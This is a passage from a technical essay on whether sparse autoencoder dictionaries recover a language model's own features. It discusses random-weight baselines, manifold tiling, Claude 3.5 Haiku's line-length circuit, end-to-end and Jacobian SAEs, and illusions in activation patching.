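In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and randomised models, and had a large Llama model describe 100 latents from each SAE and test the descriptions.

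For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but they were further apart for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A randomised network has learned nothing about language, but a given word still enters it as the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for that word, and another model can describe the latent accurately. Such a latent captures a feature of the activations but shows nothing about what the network has learned to compute.

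The latents did differ in a way that the interpretability scores missed. In later layers of the trained models, individual latents responded to a wider variety of words, while in the randomised models they mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove an SAE has found anything the network learned. They leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models, and cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. The evaluation in *AbsTopK* already leaves out automated interpretability as unreliable.

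### Which errors lose information

The commenter's description, "the right features, broken down differently", fits the toy experiment on pairs well because, as Anders notes, adding half of one pair to half of another gives back an original feature. Anders expects language models to be less tidy. A dictionary might have separate latents for the word "the" in several contexts, and Anders doesn't know how a researcher would recover a general feature for "the" from those, if the model has one.

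Absorption also keeps the information in the dictionary, but with a misleading label. The "starts with S" direction is split between a general latent and the latents for particular words. A researcher who found all of those words could reconstruct the direction, but relying on the general latent alone will give wrong answers for those words.

Hedging and a low L0 do more damage because they add things that aren't in the activation. In the cities example, the dictionary has only one direction for both ordinary cities and capitals, so no regrouping could describe each correctly. If L0 is too low, the reconstruction of a word that isn't a noun may still contain part of "noun". Interpreting a mixed latent more carefully won't remove the mixture, so the researcher has to train a better dictionary.

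A dictionary can also miss a concept entirely, as happened with most of the rare features in the synthetic test. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs may capture only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when it is only slightly stronger. The missing concept is still in the network's activations, but merging or splitting latents will not recover it from the dictionary.

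The commenter's premise is therefore reasonable for common concepts, provided the dictionary is large and its L0 is not too low. It is doubtful for rare concepts, and good scores on the standard measures add little support for it.

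## Can fragments of a curved structure be put back together?

A dictionary can contain everything a network represents about a concept and still spread it over many latents. The clearest cases are quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, age or the length of a line of text. In a language model's activation space, the values of these quantities often lie along curves, with similar values close together. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold. Each SAE latent is a straight direction, so an SAE usually approximates the curve in pieces. Trying to put the pieces back together is a good test of the commenter's claim that a mismatched dictionary mostly needs regrouping.

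### Why a dictionary tiles a curve

Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. Two latents would be enough if their strengths could be negative. A fourth latent adds no information, but it can still lower the training loss.

To see why, take *n* evenly spaced directions and an SAE that can use only one latent per point. It does best to use the nearest direction. If the angle between the point and that direction is θ, the smallest possible squared error is sin² θ, and θ is never more than π/*n*. The average error over the whole circle is

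$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. An SAE that can use two latents per point has no error at all, but its sparsity penalty still falls as *n* grows. The strengths of the two nearest latents add up to (*n*/π) tan(π/*n*) on average, which approaches 1.

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error, one active | Average total strength, two active |
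|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Real SAEs behave similarly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents. Each latent was active only on its own arc. The researchers call this "tiling the manifold" and doubt that finer tilings are easier to interpret.

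### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a manifold:

- In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape, and two are rarely active together. There might be one latent for each day of the week.
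- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, and their strengths give the position on it, like coordinates on a map.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges are active at once. One might cover the weekend, another Friday to Sunday, and a third Sunday and Monday.

To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes (six versions each of eight types), including circles, spheres, doughnuts, helices and Möbius strips. Each 128-dimensional activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at a time.

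The shapes shattered when few latents were active, and as more became active, the SAEs moved through compact capture into dilution. The test for capture was whether a shape could be reconstructed from about as many latents as it has dimensions. Scores peaked at about four active latents, which is surprisingly low because four of these shapes average about ten dimensions in total. The groups of latents belonging to each shape were clearest with roughly 8 to 16 active.

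The SAEs trained on a real model were diluted. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. They tested the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, using known manifolds such as temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. As more latents were included, the share of a manifold they explained kept rising, even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Even Matryoshka SAEs did not capture the shapes compactly.

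*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the study, gives an example in which one latent on the temperature curve responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to one scale. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. These latents divide a year into two properties instead of cutting the curve into short stretches.

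The geometry also helps explain why dictionaries vary so much between training runs. A circle has no natural starting point, so two dictionaries can divide it differently and both reconstruct it well. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across types of SAE, but that their joint description of a given manifold matched well. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable latents often lie in reproducible regions of activation space.

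### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher needs to identify which ones belong together. Comparing their directions is unreliable. In the four-latent dictionary for the circle, neighbouring latents are perpendicular and opposite ones have a cosine similarity of −1, although all four describe the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active on the same inputs. They reduce each latent to *s*ᵢ = +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

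$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Here *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures the link between latents *i* and *j* that remains after adjusting for all the others. Without this adjustment, two latents can seem directly linked just because both tend to be active alongside a third. For instance, latents for temperature and for place names may both be active in weather reports, but the link between them should weaken once the model takes a weather-report latent into account.

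A positive *J* means two latents tend to be active together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Either can suggest that they belong to the same manifold, since compact capture produces positive links and shattering produces negative ones. An algorithm therefore groups latents by the absolute value of *J*. The last step is to check that each group's activity varies along only a few dimensions, as it should if the latents describe a single shape.

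Bhalla and colleagues applied this pipeline to a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The pipeline recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without using manifold labels. It also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

So regrouping works in at least some cases, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report what share of a model's manifolds the pipeline finds, and they compared similarity measures on only three latents from each of three manifolds. Dilution is the hardest case for the method because it mixes positive and negative links and produces less distinct groups. Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping after training as "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire is developing methods to find manifolds directly.

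### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of latents with the curve they tile. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, with no direct information about how many characters each contains. It has to work out the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit. In the paper's main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

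Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that track the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so most counts activate two latents. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variation. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

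To test whether the model uses this six-dimensional space, they removed it from the activations in an early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the part of the activations that represents 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line.

The model compares the character count with the line width using attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to take information from. A head multiplies the current token's activations and each earlier token's activations by learned weights, and attends most to the earlier token whose result has the largest inner product with the current token's. In the relevant heads, the current token's activations represent the character count, and an earlier line break's activations represent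 the line width.

A simplified version shows how this detects the end of a line. Suppose a count of *i* characters lies at an angle of 2*i* degrees on a circle, and a width of *k* characters at 2*k* degrees. A head that rotates the counts by 10 degrees produces the inner product

$$\cos\big(2(k-i) - 10\big)^\circ$$

The inner product is largest when the line width *k* minus the character count *i* is 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the inner product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which keeps rising as the count grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

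The real heads do something similar with the twisting curve. One head can't measure the remaining space accurately, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a distinct output for each distance.

The latents gave a correct outline of this process, showing that the model represents the count, the line width and the remaining space separately, and which of these feed into the others. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried working without a dictionary and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Even with one, they found dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks, and had to test them on artificially wrapped text to tell them apart.

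The curve made the heads easier to understand. Described in terms of the curve, a head's work is one rotation rather than a long list of interactions between latents, such as one between "35–50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40–60 characters". Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of the latent-level account a "complexity tax". They also used the geometric account to predict correctly that other heads must be adding curvature.

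This partly supports the commenter, because the ten latents were few enough to regroup and contained nearly all the information. But it is a favourable case. The dictionary was a crosscoder, which draws on several layers, and the researchers also traced connections between latents to find the right ones. They could label every token with its exact character count, and most concepts have no equivalent label. They relied on latents alone for the parts of the task that involve the meaning of words.

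The heads in this study act on the whole curve and don't seem to cut it, unlike the network in the thought experiment, which cuts the curve in different places from the SAE.

### Curves that use up a dictionary

Tiling has a cost even if researchers can reverse it, because latents spent on one curve are unavailable for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing up a fixed number of latents. If feature *i* appears with probability *p*ᵢ, and the SAE's loss on it is *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) when it has *n*ᵢ latents, the SAE does best to minimise

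$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

An SAE can keep reducing its error on a curve by adding latents, whereas an on/off feature needs only one. Suppose the circle from the earlier example appears in 10% of activations and already has 24 latents, one of which is active at a time. A 25th would reduce the average error by about 0.000045. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, learning a new on/off feature that appears once in 22,000 activations would reduce it by the same amount, so the SAE would add a latent to the circle before learning any rarer feature.

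Whether manifolds take up most of a large dictionary's latents depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In their simulation with one manifold and α = 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

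The circle's error falls as 1/*n*², so β is 2 and the circle is not dangerous in this sense. Shapes with more dimensions need many more latents to cover finely, so their loss can fall much more slowly.

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. When they let the points on their artificial shapes vary in distance from the origin as well as direction, extra latents soon stopped helping. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of the problem in the line-length task, where dictionaries of different sizes tiled the curve in nearly the same way. But curvature may limit SAEs in other ways. *The Geometric Wall* argues that differences in curvature and dimension explain why reconstruction error varies so much from layer to layer.

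### Does the model use the curve?

Two other studies in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) intervene on curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. The first concerns steering, which researchers usually do by moving a model's activations in a straight line. A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, in a region where no day normally produces an activation.

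In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along the curve. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes produced unrelated words. On average, straight-line steering moved the outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range of answers as steering along the curve did.

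This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the curve passes through typical activations for each day, which would produce normal answers whatever the model did with the shape as a whole. In a second test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the curve. The table shows how closely the resulting path followed the curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

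| Task | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The later layers therefore respond to the shape of the curve, though less clearly for ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that straight-line steering pushes a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along a manifold keeps them closer to it. These methods require the manifold to be identified first. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing versions require labelled examples and a prescribed cyclic or sequential structure, and proposes a version that needs neither.

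The other Goodfire study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model may not use the curve a researcher would expect. It found that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. Llama does represent the months as a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by moving halfway round it.

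The model does the addition in layer 18, using 28 neurons that also handle weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. It represents the total on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. The numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 but at opposite points on the circle with period 20, so the circles together identify the number. At the position where the model adds, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

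They tested this account by copying part of the model's internal state between prompts. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. All the periods they identified divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of those circles. Across the months questions, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month. When they copied the state from "6+8=" into a months question instead, the model answered February.

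They also found the directions for these circles using only addition problems, then used those directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to make the changes ten times their natural size, which suggests that the model may also use other directions.

### What regrouping can and cannot establish

Clustering latents by when they are active still uses only the activations, so two networks that differ only after layer 19 would produce the same clusters. The pipeline could recover the unused curve from Chughtai and Bushnaq's first counterexample as easily as one the network depends on.

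A recovered manifold is therefore a hypothesis about the network's own units. Bhalla and colleagues have some evidence that Llama uses the temperature curve, because moving the activations along it gradually changed how the model described the weather. They identified the measurement-error manifold from the dictionary alone, so its role in the model's computation has not been tested. Testing that requires an intervention, and the result still depends on what the researcher changes and where.

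The commenter's optimism about regrouping looks justified for some continuous quantities. The pieces of a curve can be few enough to find, and together they can preserve nearly all of its shape. But Bushnaq was right that assembling them doesn't identify the network's units. Wurgaft and colleagues could change Llama's answer by moving along the months circle in layer 28, yet the model had already done the addition ten layers earlier, on circles used for ordinary numbers.

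## Can later computation reveal the network's own units?

Grouping latents by when they are active produces only a hypothesis about what the network uses. The commenter who defended dictionaries thought downstream computation could show how the network really groups its features. The coloured shapes are simple enough for us to check this by hand.

### Three ways to read a red square

The following calculation uses an invented example, not a result from the literature. Each object's activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The vectors for red, blue, square and circle are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE has learned the four combinations of colour and shape, so a red square activates a single latent, whose direction is midway between "red" and "square", with a strength of √2.

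Three units in the next layer take these activations as input. The first has the red vector as its input weights, so it detects red, and the second detects square in the same way. The third computes ReLU(*red* + *square* − 1), where *red* and *square* are 1 if the object has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how each unit responds when each latent is active.

| Later unit | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
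|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third unit, before its threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third unit, output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red reader responds the same way to red squares and red circles, so a researcher can merge those two latents into "red". The third unit is harder to classify. Before its threshold, its responses are the sum of the first two rows, as if it read the two properties separately. But its output is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else, so it detects the combination.

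We can distinguish the two cases by adding the responses to the red square and the blue circle, then subtracting the responses to the red circle and the blue square. The result is 0 for the first three rows and 1 for the last. It is 0 for every linear unit, because a red square and a blue circle together contain the same four vectors as a red circle and a blue square. Therefore, only a nonlinear step can show that the network uses a combination.

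Gradients can misrepresent that step. For a red square, multiplying the latent's strength by the slope of the third unit gives an attribution of 2, but removing the latent lowers the unit's output by only 1.

The commenter was therefore right that the pattern of use can distinguish separate properties from combinations. But in the example, the researcher already knows which later units to look at. In a real network, the next layer's neurons may be polysemantic too, so a researcher would have to decompose that layer correctly before using it to interpret this one.

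The work also grows quickly with the number of properties. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the SAE needs 400 latents where the network has 40 units. The red reader links to 20 latents instead of one, and the readers for all 40 properties have 800 links instead of 40. The pattern is still there, but the researcher has to find it among everything else in the layer.

A more basic problem arises if the SAE's training data contains no red hexagons. The dictionary will then have no latent for them, although the network's red reader responds to a red hexagon as it does to any other red shape. Reconstructing a red hexagon exactly would require a red square plus a blue hexagon minus a blue square, but ordinary latents can't have negative strengths. If only two latents can be active, the best reconstruction is half a red square plus half a blue hexagon. The red reader would then receive 0.5 instead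 of 1.

This limits the commenter's claim that the two descriptions are equivalent. The attributions of the red combinations add up to the attribution of "red" only for combinations that the dictionary contains. A researcher who works out the pattern can extend it to red hexagons, but doing so replaces the dictionary's description with the network's.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

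Instead of consulting the later layers after training, researchers can use them to train the dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this in a study led by Apollo Research, about eight months before Chughtai and Bushnaq published their argument. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the language model in place of the real activation and ran the remaining layers. The loss compares the resulting predictions, **ŷ**, with the original ones, **y**:

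$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. This loss doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the activation itself, so the SAE can ignore patterns that don't affect the output.

Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE could produce the right output in the wrong way, for instance by activating a computation in the later layers that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore trained a second version with an extra loss term that penalises differences between every later layer's activations with and without the SAE.

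They compared three SAEs in the middle of GPT-2 small that did similar damage to the model's predictions. The original model's prediction loss was 3.139.

| Training method | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the others. Giving it a larger dictionary or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that standard dictionaries use some of their capacity on structure that matters little to the output. But end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

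But the worry about wrong paths was justified. With the plain end-to-end SAE, later-layer activations were much further from the originals than with the standard SAE, although the final predictions were equally good. Two plain end-to-end SAEs with different seeds also learned quite different features. Many dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same output, so matching the output doesn't identify the network's own units. Training the SAE to match later-layer activations as well made the features much more consistent across seeds and kept those activations close to the ones produced by a standard SAE.

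In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later moved activations along the directions of different latents and measured how much the model's predictions changed. End-to-end latents had no stronger effects than ordinary ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspected that end-to-end SAEs achieve their low loss by using parts of activation space that the model's own activations rarely reach.

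Researchers have also tried to reduce the compute this training needs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) examines a version that trains an SAE normally on the first 95% of the data and adds the KL term only for the last 5%, which was 25 million of 500 million tokens in its main experiments.

End-to-end training works best on Chughtai and Bushnaq's first counterexample, where the activations contain a curve that the network does not use. It does not solve the third. If later layers use both colour and shape, a dictionary of separate properties and a dictionary of combinations can both reproduce the output perfectly. The KL term is then zero for both, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. As in an ordinary SAE, that penalty is lower for the combinations.

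### Choosing latents by their effect

A standard SAE can waste latents because its loss treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of changing GPT-2's activations could vary a thousandfold depending on the direction of the change. For small changes, the gradient of the model's prediction loss was a much better guide to the effect than the size of the change.

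They used this to modify a TopK autoencoder. Instead of ranking latents by value alone, their gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}|\big)$$

where *z*ᵢ is the latent's value, **d**ᵢ its direction and **g** the gradient. The constant β, which they set to 100,000, determines how much the gradient matters.

For example, suppose an autoencoder can keep only one of two latents. The first has a value of 3, and the slope of the loss along its direction is 0.1. The second has a value of 1 and a slope of 0.5. An ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the first. The gradient SAE scores them 30,003 and 50,001, so it keeps the second. Training on that input updates only the selected latents, so over time the dictionary adapts to directions that affect the output.

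In GPT-2 small, this preserved the model's predictions slightly better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder did. The difference in steering was larger. Olmo and colleagues worked out which words each latent should promote, then added its direction to the activations in unrelated texts. On average, the gradient SAE's latents raised the probability of their words more than five times as much as the TopK latents did, mostly because fewer of them had no effect. They also affected other words less. Three human raters, who judged 384 latents without knowing which SAE they came from, found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

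These results show that gradients help find influential directions, but influencing the next word is not quite the same as being a unit of the computation. A feature in the middle of a network may matter mainly because other features depend on it. This steering test would give such a feature a low score if its direct effect on particular words were small or scattered. Olmo and colleagues also note that small changes to a real activation may barely affect the loss, even in a direction where a larger change would matter.

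*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) leaves the dictionary unchanged and uses gradients after training to find the latents that most influence a given output. The paper reports that these latents are better for steering. This method helps researchers decide which latents to examine, but it cannot correct latents that group concepts wrongly.

Attribution dictionary learning would build the estimated effects into the training objective. Bushnaq was enthusiastic about the general idea but reported that, in his limited experience, attributions were very hard to optimise for sparsity and the results depended heavily on the settings. His experience came from the project to split a network's weights, where many other things were going on, so he warned against assuming that ordinary SAEs would behave the same way. Similarly, Olmo and colleagues used gradients only to select latents because they found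 that including gradients in the SAE's loss tended to be "unstable and expensive".

### Penalising the links between latents

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested decomposing several layers together and penalising the connections between their features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that contains its neurons. They trained one SAE on the MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, aiming to make each output latent depend on only a few input latents. They compare this to programming, where a function with five arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000.

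The strength of each link is the derivative of an output latent with respect to an input latent. The table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian, *J*. The loss adds the sizes of its entries to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

Here **x** and **y** are the MLP's input and output, and *k* is the number of latents each SAE keeps active. Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each have about a billion possible links. But with *k* = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them matter for any one token, so the calculation is feasible. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

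In Pythia models, the method greatly reduced the number of strong links with little loss in reconstruction quality, provided λ was not too large. The latents were about as interpretable as before. Farnik and colleagues also applied the method to networks with random weights, which automated interpretability scores fail to distinguish from trained ones. Links were much sparser in trained networks than in random ones, and the new penalty helped the trained networks more. The method therefore detects something the network learned, which is better evidence than a plausible label.

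A derivative only measures the effect of a small change, so a link could look weak and still matter. To check for this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1, a large change given that their median strength was 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. This is reassuring, but they changed only one latent at a time, so they didn't test for interactions like the one between red and square.

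Penalising links also doesn't necessarily favour the network's own units. Suppose a layer simply passes on colour and shape. With separate colour and shape latents on both sides of the layer, a red square uses two links, one from red to red and one from square to square. With a latent for each combination, it uses only one, from red square to red square. For 20 colours and 20 shapes, the separate latents give the simpler graph overall, with 40 links instead of 400. But the penalty is applied to one input at a time, so it can still favour the combinations.

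Farnik and colleagues tested only single MLPs of an older design, and they left the difficult task of interpreting the linked pairs to future work. Transcoders also use an MLP's inputs and outputs, but they approximate its computation with a wider, sparser layer instead of linking two dictionaries.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

The natural way to test a feature, whatever method produced it, is to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't use it.

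They studied activation patching, another name for the interchange interventions in the letter-matching task. A small example with two activations shows the problem. The first activation varies with the input, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output and is 0 for every normal input. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both.

Copying the first input's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the second run changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1. The unused activation supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch converted it into a value of the second activation that never normally occurs. This makes the diagonal misleadingly appear to represent that difference and control the output. Copying either activation alone, or both together, does not change the output.

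Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Their task resembled the one with Juana and Kristi. If Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something away, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers used an optimisation method to find a direction that seemed to represent which name came first, then copied its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. A successful patch would shrink or reverse the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

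They tried this in both an MLP's neurons and the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they had found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
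| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction had a considerable effect, but most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later components can't read. Copying all the neurons even strengthened the right answer slightly. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Patching there is safer because all the information from earlier layers has to pass through that point.

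Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction in the MLP even after replacing its weights with random ones. They also found the illusion when they changed which facts GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city where a landmark stands. They expect the illusion to be common wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

Their directions came from searching for a strong effect on the output, whereas an ordinary SAE learns from the activations alone. Ordinary latents are therefore less likely to pass the test through this loophole, although one that mixes an unused direction with a dormant one still could. The risk is greater for end-to-end SAEs, which are also trained for their effect on the output. Removing the unreadable part and patching the whole activation are useful checks for any method that optimises for such an effect.

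### Reading a feature and changing it

Interventions can also mislead if the researcher uses the wrong direction. When features overlap, the best direction for reading a feature differs from the best direction for changing it, which researchers call the predict/control discrepancy.

The first two latents in the small SAE example near the beginning had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Let their strengths be *a* and *b*. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises *a* by 1 and leaves *b* unchanged, so this is the right direction for steering *a*. But measuring the activation along (1, 0) gives *a* + 0.6*b*, which mixes the two. The weights (1, −0.75) cancel the second latent's contribution and give exactly *a*. Steering along (1, −0.75) would be a mistake, because it raises *a* by about 1.56 and lowers *b* by about 0.94.

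An SAE's encoder gives the reading directions and its decoder gives the writing directions, so researchers should steer with the decoder. The difference also complicates finding the network's own units in its later weights. A neuron that reads the first feature cleanly has weights along (1, −0.75), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to the feature's own direction. In a crowded layer, the two directions could differ much more. A researcher who compares latents with later weights may therefore see a mismatch even when the latent is correct. The calculation with coloured shapes avoided this problem because all its directions were perpendicular.

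### Latents that match a feature but never detect it

A latent can point in exactly the same direction as a feature and still fail to detect it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this with a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, and presented the features one at a time. A matched latent is "causally inert" if it is never active when its feature is present.

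A good SAE matched all 22 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and two of the matching latents were inert. A deliberately poor SAE matched 18 features at this threshold, and three of those latents were inert. The paper's abstract gives a much higher inert share of 77%, from an earlier run. It describes this as a share of the features that passed the threshold, but the figure is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, including those that did not pass.

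The two inert latents in the good SAE had nearly perfect directions, with similarities above 0.999. The toy network stored pairs of features as opposite directions. Bal's matching ignored signs, so it assigned both features in a pair to the same latent. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so this latent was active for one feature and off for the other.

Because the latent never detected the feature, removing the latent had no effect on it. But pushing the activation in the direction opposite to the latent raised the feature's output, changing it by up to 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs. Since the same latent was useless for monitoring the feature but very good for steering it, success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

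The audit tested only the closest latent for each feature, so it doesn't rule out that another of the 128 latents detected a feature that seemed to be missing. It is stronger evidence that a standard way of matching latents to features can fail than that the SAE missed the features. The clean results also come from a single toy network.

Bal then examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts, each with eight example prompts and eight counterexamples. With a looser similarity threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven matches was inert. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal had no known list of features and had to estimate each concept's direction from the prompts, so poor estimates could explain some of these results.

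### Can one recognise a real feature without the data?

If features belong to the network, we should be able to recognise them from the network. Stefan Heimersheim turned this idea into a test in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* A researcher receives five directions from an SAE and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to tell them apart. The researcher can use the network and an individual prompt, but not the dataset.

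Heimersheim gives an example of what the test should catch. Suppose a language model's training data includes no Wikipedia articles, but the SAE's data does. The SAE may learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format because this helps it reconstruct the activations. Heimersheim would not count this latent as a feature of the model, because nothing in the model's training favored setting aside a direction for that format.

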